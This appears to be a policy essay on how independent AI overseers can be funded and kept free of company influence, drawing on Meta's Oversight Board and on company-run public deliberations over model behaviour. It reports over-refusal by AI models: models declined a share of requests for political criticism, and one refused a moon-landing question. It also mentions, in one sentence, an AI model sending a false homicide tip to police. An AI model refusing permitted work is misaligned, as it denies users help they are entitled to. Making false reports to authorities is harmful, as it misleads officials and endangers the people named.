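Reforms have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying those who judge them. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, which stops a borrower from paying only for a rating it likes, but the borrower can still take its next bond to another agency. In 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission backed compulsory rotation of company auditors, but it was not adopted. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

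### What each funding design fixes

The designs below differ in how much they weaken three of the ways the company can influence the overseer. None of them limits the company's influence through information or later jobs, which need separate rules on access to information and on moving between employers.

| Design | Company's choice of overseer | Hope of renewal | Company's control of the budget |
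|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable trust | Remains | Gone until the money runs low | Gone for money already paid in |
| Endowment | Remains | Gone | Mostly gone, unless costs outgrow the income |
| Levy on several companies | Gone if an independent body hires | Weaker | Weaker |
| Central pool with assigned reviewers | Gone | Mostly gone | Gone if companies can't cut their payments |
| Fixed, non-renewable terms | Remains | Gone for members, but not for the organisation | Remains |
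| Mixed funders | Remains | Weaker | Weaker |

An irrevocable trust, such as the one Meta set up for its Oversight Board, protects an overseer only as long as the money lasts. An overseer with ten years of funding has little to fear in year two but more by year nine, when the money is running out. It helps to set the date of the next payment well before the fund runs low.

An endowment avoids that problem because the overseer lives on the investment income, but it costs much more. Funding an overseer that needs $20 million a year costs at most $200 million for ten years, while an endowment that pays out 4% a year would have to hold $500 million. If a developer gave that sum in its own shares, the overseer would lose money whenever a harsh finding lowered the share price, so the endowment should sell them. An endowed overseer can also become lazy or eccentric, and nobody can cut its funding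 if it does.

A levy spreads the cost over several companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent version, in a term sheet published in October. It proposes a small body that would judge companies' public answers to three questions: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. AI developers and large investors would pay into a pooled account run at arm's length. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the money, and the body would need two years of committed funding before it published its first judgement. No funder would see a judgement early unless it was the organisation being judged.

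A cap of 20% requires at least five payers. If the six companies that signed the Washington accord split the cost equally, each would pay about 17%. If one left, the remaining five would each pay exactly 20%. If a second left, the body would have to find an investor to fill the gap or break its own rule. The levy therefore protects the body if one angry company withdraws, but much less if two or three withdraw together. It also leaves the body dependent on an industry whose members may all prefer lenient oversight, though each might welcome harsh judgement of a rival.

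The term sheet gives members fixed three-year terms but guarantees money for only two years. It would be safer to match the two. Under a sunset clause, the body dissolves if no developer or fund has taken part after two years. This prevents an ignored body from continuing just for show, but it also means that companies could end the body by all staying away, although a single participant would be enough to keep it going. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

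*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press also argues for a common fund, partly because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the work. It proposes that the Frontier Model Forum convene the companies and provide the initial funding. The Forum is industry-led, so the companies would still be close to the decision on who gets paid.

A central pool with assigned reviewers is the closest to what worked in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. Assignment is harder in AI than in pollution auditing because evaluators are fewer and less alike. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist organisations. One group may know about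 biological risks and another about deception. A clearinghouse could draw at random among the groups qualified for each question, but for some questions there may be only one or two.

Fixed, non-renewable terms remove a member's hope of reappointment, but they may increase the influence of hopes for a later job, since members know when they will need one. In Gujarat, false reports were common despite a three-year limit on auditing the same plant. An audit firm that lost one plant could still use its reputation for leniency to win another.

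Mixed funding helps only if the funders have different interests. AI evaluators already rely on a mix of philanthropy and company payments. Brundage and colleagues list further options, including payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But insurers have less reason to care about harm that their policies don't cover, and a catastrophe would probably exceed any policy's limit. The paper recommends no single model because there is so little evidence about which works.

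### The rules for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have started to write their own standards. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit evaluator founded and chairs. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further. It says developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. Its funding arrangements should make it confident of surviving an unflattering report, and its access should equal that of highly privileged employees.

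These rules deal well with the Enron problem, and the access rule deals with control of information, if developers follow it. But the rules let the developer choose its evaluator. In this respect, the ban on payment that depends on findings resembles the 2008 credit-rating agreement, which left the borrower free to shop around among agencies. The rules also don't specify which funding arrangement would give an evaluator that confidence, which is the hardest part to solve.

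Later employment is the weakest point. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the AEF-1 checklist for covering only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start next month, could truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures. Readers can discount a finding when they know about such a conflict, but they still don't know by how much.

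Other fields have stricter rules. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Applying a four-year ban to AI would exclude many of the people who understand the systems, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that such people have often worked for a developer or will later. They want a cooling-off period between working for a developer and working in oversight. Another option is the American Heart Association's rule for its guideline panels, which Bak-Coleman cites when discussing competitors. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

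AEF-1 requires that the developer under evaluation have no "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from having such control. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, an interpretability company that received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If the stake had any effect, it might well make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, which would make its findings less reliable, as leniency would.

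In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that many of the forum's twelve members share board members and donors, often from the effective altruism movement, which has funded AI safety heavily. This matters for mixed funding because organisations that share donors are less diverse than they look. Bak-Coleman also calls their evaluations captured, which is a bigger leap. Many of these donors worry about catastrophic risk, so their influence could push evaluators towards alarm as easily as leniency.

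Practice is behind the standards. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo Research, an evaluator with an obvious stake in the subject, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on the developer's decisions.

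### From pollution readings to value judgements

In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney and repeat the reading. Some AI findings can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack, another evaluator can rerun the test, provided it gets the same version of the model. The whole Gujarat package, including paying evaluators for accuracy, could apply to these questions.

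Only some of this carries over to a panel that decides how much risk the public should accept, because there is no correct reading to check its answer against. Paying for accuracy would be harmful there, since the panel could only be scored against what other panels said, and members would earn more by guessing the majority view than by giving their own. Random assignment and a flat fee from a pool still make sense, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer.

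Researchers can sometimes measure bias in value judgements by comparing overseers paid by different funders, as Strobl and Xia did. If company-funded panels approved 70% of proposals and independently funded panels approved 50% of similar ones, the panels' funding or selection would probably be affecting the result, even though nobody could say which approvals were wrong. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size would require roughly 90 decisions from each kind of panel. A board that rules on individual posts could collect that many fairly quickly, but a body that rules on major model releases might need years.

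The Gujarat auditors also worked from a fixed list of pollutants and legal limits, so a plant couldn't pay them to study something else. An AI overseer often has no such list. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators disagree even about what counts as a dangerous capability. The drug trials are probably a better guide here, since their sponsors could influence the result before anyone collected data, by choosing what to compare the drug with.

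The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to fine a plant or cut off its electricity, which made a truthful report expensive for a dirty plant. Few AI overseers have such power. Separating an overseer from the company's money can make its reports more honest, but the company also needs a reason to act on them.

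## Meta's Oversight Board as a test of the single-company model

Meta has promised to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on whether a disputed post stays up, which gives the board a power that most evaluators lack. The board has worked under that promise for more than five years, longer than any other body that can overrule the technology company funding it. It judges social media posts, so its record is only indirect evidence about AI oversight. But it has already experienced much of what a company-funded AI overseer could expect, including a loss of interest at Meta.

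Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018, when the company was in serious trouble. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), lists privacy scandals, electoral interference and allegations of involvement in human rights abuses. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, write that the company "wanted out of the hotseat". Both sit on the board, so this is close to an insider's admission that Facebook wanted to share the blame for hard choices.

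### The trust, the charter and the bylaws

Meta funds the Oversight Board and its staff through an irrevocable trust. According to the board, the trustees can spend the money only on running and overseeing the board. In March 2026 Meta was still the only contributor, as Just Security noted.

The board has about 20 members from around the world who are experts in areas such as free speech and human rights. According to Meta's *oversight board facts*, current and former Meta employees can't join, nor can spouses of current employees, and Meta can't fire a member.

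The charter sets out the board's powers. Amending it requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. Meta therefore can't amend the charter on its own to reduce the board's powers, but it can veto any expansion of them. The bylaws contain the detailed procedures, and whose consent is needed to change them depends on the part. Meta can rewrite the community standards, its rules for users, without anyone's consent.

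In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, compares its work to a court reviewing legislation. Members first ask whether Meta applied its community standards correctly, as a court would apply a statute. They then ask whether the standard itself is compatible with international human rights law, for instance whether users had fair notice of the rule and whether the penalty was proportionate. Meta can't rewrite human rights law, so at least one of the board's criteria is outside the company's control. But if a standard fails the second test, the board can only recommend that Meta change it.

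Even the board's binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that the rulings look like court rulings but "technically bind no one", and that the board exists at Meta's whim. Yoshino answers that Meta has always kept its promise.

### From a user's appeal to a ruling

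Users can appeal to the board when they disagree with Meta's decision on a post, and Meta can also refer cases. The board reviews a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives.

In one case, Meta had left up a post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Together, the picture and caption told trans people to kill themselves. The board found that the post broke Meta's rules on suicide and self-injury and its rules against attacks on trans people, and told Meta to take it down, which Meta did. The board also asked whether Meta trained its moderators well enough to recognise such coded attacks. Meta had to respond publicly to the board's recommendations but could decline them.

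Yoshino is proud of this ruling but doesn't think it was difficult. Anyone who looked at the post properly would have seen that it broke the rules, and Meta had no interest in defending it. Meta gives up very little by accepting binding rulings if they mostly correct mistakes it is happy to correct.

The case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, was more demanding. In a speech posted on Facebook, he threatened his political opponents with bats. Meta found that the video broke its rules on incitement but left it up as newsworthy. The board rejected that exception and ordered Meta to remove the video. Yoshino recalls that members waited nervously, because Hun Sen could have responded by banning Facebook or shutting down the country's internet. Meta removed the video, as it had promised to do if the board ordered it, despite some risk to its business in Cambodia. The board had also recommended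 suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta had kept the right to make that decision itself, and it declined.

### Donald Trump's suspension

On 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely. It then asked the Oversight Board whether that was right. On 5 May the board agreed that Trump had broken the rules by praising the rioters but found that the rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension, according to its later summary of the case. It gave Facebook six months to fix this.

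The company replied within about a month. It set Trump's suspension at two years, and in January 2023 it announced that he could return. The Columbia Journalism Review had cited reporting that people who knew Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, thought he would stall until time ran out.

The ruling made Facebook replace an open-ended ban with a penalty that had a set length and a review date. This was a real constraint on how the company treated one of the most powerful people in the world, but the company chose the length and later decided alone whether the danger had passed.

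The board could perhaps have set a penalty itself. By sending the question back, it refused to take all the blame for a decision that would anger millions of people either way. This counts in the board's favour, because it shows that a company can't rely on an overseer to take the blame for its decisions.

### More than 200 decisions

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, by Yoshino and Lemos's count. Meta had given it more than $280 million, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, published in April. That is very roughly $1.4 million per decision, although the money also pays for the recommendations and some of it was meant for later years.

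Critics have long called the board slow. It made two hundred decisions in a little over five years, about 40 a year, and a single decision can take months, although the board can choose to move faster. Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, thinks the complaint about small numbers is misguided. In Klonick's view, most disputes involve plain enforcement errors, which Meta willingly reverses one by one, so a board adds more by choosing cases that reveal a wider problem. This is a good answer to the complaint about volume, but it is less convincing on speed, because a post that incites violence may do most of its harm in its first few days, and a ruling months later mainly helps with similar posts in the future.

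The second complaint is that the board's remit is too narrow, since Meta has bound itself only on leaving posts up or taking them down. In its defence, the board can point to its non-binding recommendations. Before he joined, Yoshino kept asking whether the board's decisions would be binding, because he didn't want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings, because they deal with why mistakes happen. Klonick reports that senior people at Meta who had tried to kill the board also came to value it, partly because it does hard thinking for the policy team. A board that managers find useful is more likely to survive, but it may also be tempted to put staying useful to them ahead of its independence.

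### What the 75% figure hides

The board is supposed to have most effect through its recommendations, so the share that Meta adopts matters a lot. The figure usually cited, about 75%, is the board's own count. Yoshino and Lemos describe it as adoption "either whole or in part", while Engadget describes it as Meta agreeing to at least some changes in response, which sounds like a weaker standard.

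Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this count can't be used to check the board's percentage. If the board's 75% applied to all 326, Meta would have adopted about 245 at least in part and rejected about 80.

The figure would still be 75% if Meta had carried out 60 of those 245 in full and a small part of each of the other 185. It would also be 75% if Meta had accepted every request for clearer wording and refused every request that would reduce its revenue. Because the board decides what to ask for, members who want to be effective may avoid recommendations they expect Meta to reject, which would raise the adoption rate while making the board less ambitious. None of this shows that the real record is poor, but a developer could set up an AI overseer,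 report 75% adoption and have changed almost nothing important.

Better evidence would link each recommendation to a measured result, and Turner gives one example. On the board's advice, Meta began sending users more specific notices when it removed content that a government had reported as illegal. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and for content restricted under local law it approached 100%. These are Meta's own measurements, but they do measure what happened to users.

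Labels on manipulated media are a less successful example. In early 2024 the board reviewed an altered video of President Biden and objected that Meta's policy focused on the technology used to make a fake and neglected the harm it could do. Meta introduced new labels, which Yoshino cites as a success. Two years later, fabricated footage of war in the Middle East was reaching hundreds of millions of viewers. On 10 March 2026 the board called on Meta to improve its labelling and help users recognise such content (Oversight Board, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*). By September it was describing Meta's deepfake rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell 2026). The 2024 recommendation presumably still counts as adopted. Part of the problem is that the technology improved faster than the policy, and any AI overseer should expect its own advice to become outdated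 in the same way.

### January 2025

Zuckerberg had once explained the board by saying that Facebook shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. In January 2025, he announced several such decisions, which Meta had made without consulting the board. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, dropped hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts, which it would now remove only if users reported them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported that critics were asking what the board was for. Zuckerberg had reportedly led the push for the changes after meeting Trump, who was about to return to office.

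Meta seems to have been within its rights under the board's mandate. It had sometimes asked for the board's advice on major policy changes, but it could choose when to ask and could withdraw a request. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on moderating content about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the board called "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022).

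The changes also weakened rulings the board had already made. Yoshino notes that the post in the curtain case broke the rules against anti-trans content that Meta had "at the time". Meta's rules on suicide would probably still prohibit that post, but a similar attack that didn't mention suicide might now be allowed. Meta writes the rules that the board applies, so it can obey every ruling and still undo the reasoning behind it.

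A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the board's members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition argued that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". Most of Axon's ethics board had resigned when Axon ignored it, but Meta's board carried on. In April 2025 it published rulings that criticised the changes as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It also made 17 recommendations, which Meta said it would answer within 60 days.

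The board let Meta leave up posts about trans people's access to bathrooms but made it remove posts with racist slurs. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that welcomed Meta's changes, reports in *meta oversight board fumes as facebook ends censorship initiatives* that Meta, in its reply to Reuters, welcomed the decisions that left content up or restored it and did not address the ones that ordered removal.

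The members who stayed did gain something. Later in 2025, Meta asked for the board's opinion on extending Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, to countries outside the United States. It also agreed to let the board review a decision to disable an account, which Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* described as a potentially significant expansion of its role. On Community Notes, the board was helping to adjust a decision that Zuckerberg had already made, since Meta had adopted the policy at home without consulting it. That was still better than no consultation, which is what resignation would have led to.

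### The 2028 money

Meta's announced payments have become much smaller over time.

| Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Setting up the trust |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three more years |
| 2024 | At least $30 million | Operations until 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Operations through 2028 |

On 2 April 2026 the newsletter Platformer, citing sources, reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) placed the news in the context of a year in which Meta had dismantled much of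 its moderation work and handed more of it to AI and users.

Later that month a Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". But a source familiar with the board told Engadget that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 money, which was already less than in earlier years, while the two sides discussed the board's future.

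In May the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced the top-up in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Meta would pay more into the irrevocable trust and keep referring difficult cases and responding publicly to recommendations. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* cites Reuters for the amount. It is hard to tell how much of this was new. If Meta had committed funding to 2028 before April, as its spokesperson said, some of the May payment may have fulfilled an earlier promise.

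The trust worked as designed, and nobody has reported Meta taking back money it had paid in. But it protected only the money in the trust, and the pressure began more than two years before the funding was due to end. A smaller budget also weakens a board, even if nobody pressures its members, because it leaves fewer staff to prepare cases.

There is little sign that the talks softened the board's public findings. The board criticised Meta's handling of AI content in March, while the board's funding was uncertain, and did so more harshly in September, after the top-up. But outsiders can't see which cases it would have taken with a secure budget, or which recommendations members considered but dropped. The general evidence on paid overseers suggests that influence often works through such choices.

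Yoshino answers the charge of dependence by asking what the alternative is. He says the board sees Meta's operations only through a "keyhole", but that this is far more than anyone else outside the company sees. This is a reasonable defence of the board's existence but a weaker defence of its funding. Yoshino more or less accepts the weakness on funding, saying that if the board were starting today, Meta would not be the only company paying for it.

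### Looking for work with AI developers

Finding other clients would reduce the board's dependence on Meta, and its members have become more interested in AI. In December 2025 Carozza told Engadget that the board had had "really preliminary" conversations with other technology companies and that generative AI had created new interest. In *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) he promised guidance for the whole industry, including on the design of language models. In May the board asked for public comments on how companies should govern chatbots used by 13- to 17-year-olds (Oversight Board, *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds*, 2026).

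The board can publish guidance for anyone, but it can't formally work for another company unless Meta approves changes to the governing documents. According to Engadget, talks began in autumn 2025, and Meta had not agreed by April 2026. Meta had readily approved an earlier amendment, when the trust funded a European body for settling moderation disputes, but AI developers are now its direct competitors. Board members have received confidential briefings on Meta's systems for years, and Meta has an understandable interest in where that knowledge goes. It may also not want to share its overseer with competitors.

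This left the board in a bad position. Meta had long encouraged it to find other sources of money, and some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to working with it. But Meta could refuse the permission the board needed for this work and also hold back part of the 2028 money. Platformer reported one possible solution: the board's trust would create a new entity to do similar work for other platforms. A developer that sets up an overseer now could avoid the problem by writing into the first charter that the overseer may take on other clients, with rules for protecting confidential information. The developer has less reason to agree to this once the overseer is working and producing findings it dislikes.

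Carozza did not mention any such permission in his May announcement. He wrote that the new money would help Meta with its most consequential content decisions, and that the board would "share the lessons" of social media with AI developers.

Some members had already started doing so. Soon after Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, Suzanne Nossel criticised it in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She found the 80-page text heartening in places but also "deeply alarming", and complained that it was about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos repeat her criticisms that nothing enforces the constitution and that it doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users. Yoshino would rather companies relied on human rights law than on ethics, which he considers too subjective when a small group inside a company writes the rules.

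Nossel told Engadget that she wasn't directly pitching the board to Anthropic. Still, the board's only funder is losing interest, and its members would benefit if AI companies decided they needed a board, so their advice should get somewhat less weight. Readers can easily check the criticism about enforcement independently, and it is stronger than any claim that this particular board should do the enforcing.

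In July 2026 the board published a study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The board asked language models for flyers, poems and other material criticising governments and leaders in different countries, and used Freedom House ratings to group the countries as permissive or restrictive. The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The study covered ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta itself, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

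The board knows this kind of problem well, and the finding is useful, but the averages can't explain the gap. Developers may have trained the models to be cautious about places where criticism is dangerous, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data. In a Meta case, the board could ask the company about this, and Meta would have to respond publicly to the board's recommendations. The other developers had made no commitments to the board. It could test their models because anyone can prompt a chatbot, but it had no access to the companies' internal information.

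The Oversight Board made its most direct appeal on 1 October 2026, days after six companies, including Meta, signed the Washington safety accord. In an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), the board backed independent oversight but argued that the design mattered. Sina Finance (2026) reported its main conditions, which were that an oversight body must have diverse members, must not work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The last condition is awkward coming from a board with a single corporate funder. The board can answer that its independence comes from the trust and from members whom Meta can't fire, but its experience that spring had shown how much those protections don't cover.

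It's also unclear how well experience with moderating posts prepares anyone to judge AI. Carozza and Nossel point out that social media moderation is mainly about what users post, while disputes over chatbots are about what the company's own product tells them. In late 2025, they compared Meta's roughly 80 pages of community standards with a use policy for Meta AI of just over three pages, which would give an overseer much less to apply. Frazier told Yoshino that it is fairly easy to decide that a call for trans people to kill themselves should come down, but that deciding whether a company should release an agent that could replace thousands of workers takes expertise, time and resources that few bodies have. Yoshino replied that the principles of governance still apply when the subject is different.

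This kind of oversight would probably work for questions like the ones in the July study, where a board could review a sample of refusals and ask for a change in the next version of the model. Timing is a bigger obstacle for decisions about releases. The Oversight Board usually rules after Meta has acted, and Meta can then restore or remove the post. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded or undo an attack carried out with the model's help. An overseer would therefore have to rule before the release, and waiting months for a ruling would be much more expensive for a developer.

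## Public deliberation paid for by AI companies

The members of Meta's Oversight Board are experts, and Meta's users did not help choose them. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid to ask ordinary people how AI should behave. These exercises can reach thousands of people within weeks, but each company has kept the right not to follow the answers.

### How a deliberation runs

Organisers set a question, recruit participants, brief them, let them exchange views, measure their opinions and hand the results to the company. The company can steer the outcome at each step, sometimes without meaning to. Anthropic's 2023 exercise is the easiest to examine, because the organisers published most of their choices. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write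 a constitution for an AI model.

The organisers asked participants how a chatbot should behave but not whether Anthropic should release one, so they had no chance to discuss the bigger decision.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, though its tools couldn't match them on race. The organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because trial runs without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% hadn't, and chatbots would affect many of them too.

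The briefing consisted of instructions, frequently asked questions and 21 example statements. Seven of the examples came from the constitution Anthropic already used, and the organisers wrote the rest to cover a range of views. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples changed the result much, because mainly the first few voters would have seen them. In trial runs without examples, participants were confused and made irrelevant proposals.

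Participants exchanged views on Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. Deliberation was limited because participants could answer an argument only by voting on it or writing another statement. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. They dropped the idea that AI should report illegal activity because the chatbot had no means of doing so. An Anthropic model has since sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, so the public's view on such reporting might now be useful to the company.

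Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, with about 65% of them in the larger group. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, so a statement needed support from both groups to score well. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 cut-off for the final constitution.

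*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. The score partly addresses this. Suppose everyone in the larger group supports a statement but only half of the smaller group does. Overall support is about 82%, but the score is 0.5, so the statement fails. But this protects only minorities that vote alike on many statements. If 5% of each group, perhaps people with a particular disability, rejected a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily.

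The organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought a document of similar length was more likely to work in training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

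Most of these choices were reasonable, and the organisers released the data and code so that others could try different ones. But employees of the company and its partner made the choices, and each choice could have changed the result.

### Two constitutions and two models

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept the rest of the training the same. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also focused more than Anthropic's on what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

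| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings come from people who compared two models' answers side by side. A lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, a difference Huang and colleagues describe as only just statistically significant. The helpfulness scores were too close to show which model was more helpful.

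When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every ideology, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take a side. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their wishes would give answers less like their own.

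Landemore concludes from the experiment that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The bias scores partly support this, but the harmlessness ratings are slight evidence against it, and the team trained only one model on each constitution. Anthropic's staff could also have written a principle about disability without consulting the public. The experiment is stronger evidence that a company can use public input in training a model without damaging it, which was less obvious in 2023.

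It's also unclear how closely the model followed what the public wrote. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such constitutions, points out that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

Anthropic made little use of the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that one clause from the exercise went into the training of a model that Anthropic released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore complains that the public had no part in it. Anthropic can't have left the public out for lack of reach, since in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, in a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

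### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to develop methods for public deliberation. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) set out ten grants of $100,000, each for an experiment with at least 500 participants. That is at most $200 per participant, and the money also had to cover staff and software. The teams had 14 weeks from selection to the deadline for a public report.

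Applicants could suggest their own questions, but the programme covered only how models behave. OpenAI's list included whether a chatbot should offer emotional support and when it should give medical advice. Its reason for the limit was that researchers could change a model to match the public's answer and compare it with the original. This was a fair technical reason, but the limit also excluded decisions about releases. OpenAI said from the start that the results wouldn't be binding and that the answers mattered less than better methods.

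Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked the ten winners. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the winners' findings, which were mixed. One team worked with American participants on chatbot guidelines, including some on vaccine information, and every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But in every session the team ran, a small group thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote would have overruled them.

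Recruiting participants was harder. Some teams found that people who signed up online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave. An organiser who worries only about attracting anxious people may therefore correct for the wrong bias. Most teams also struggled to reach people with poor access to technology. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler found discussions hard to transcribe because speech recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog and other local languages.

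OpenAI responded by setting up a team to collect public input and build it into its models. Landemore, who had advised the grant programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close" to what OpenAI's reach could support.

The new team's work was more closely tied to OpenAI's products. The company publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about the same size in 19 countries. Participants each saw five to 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average.

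That figure is less reassuring than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of answers at a time, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the reasoning model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and would have appeared even with a different Spec.

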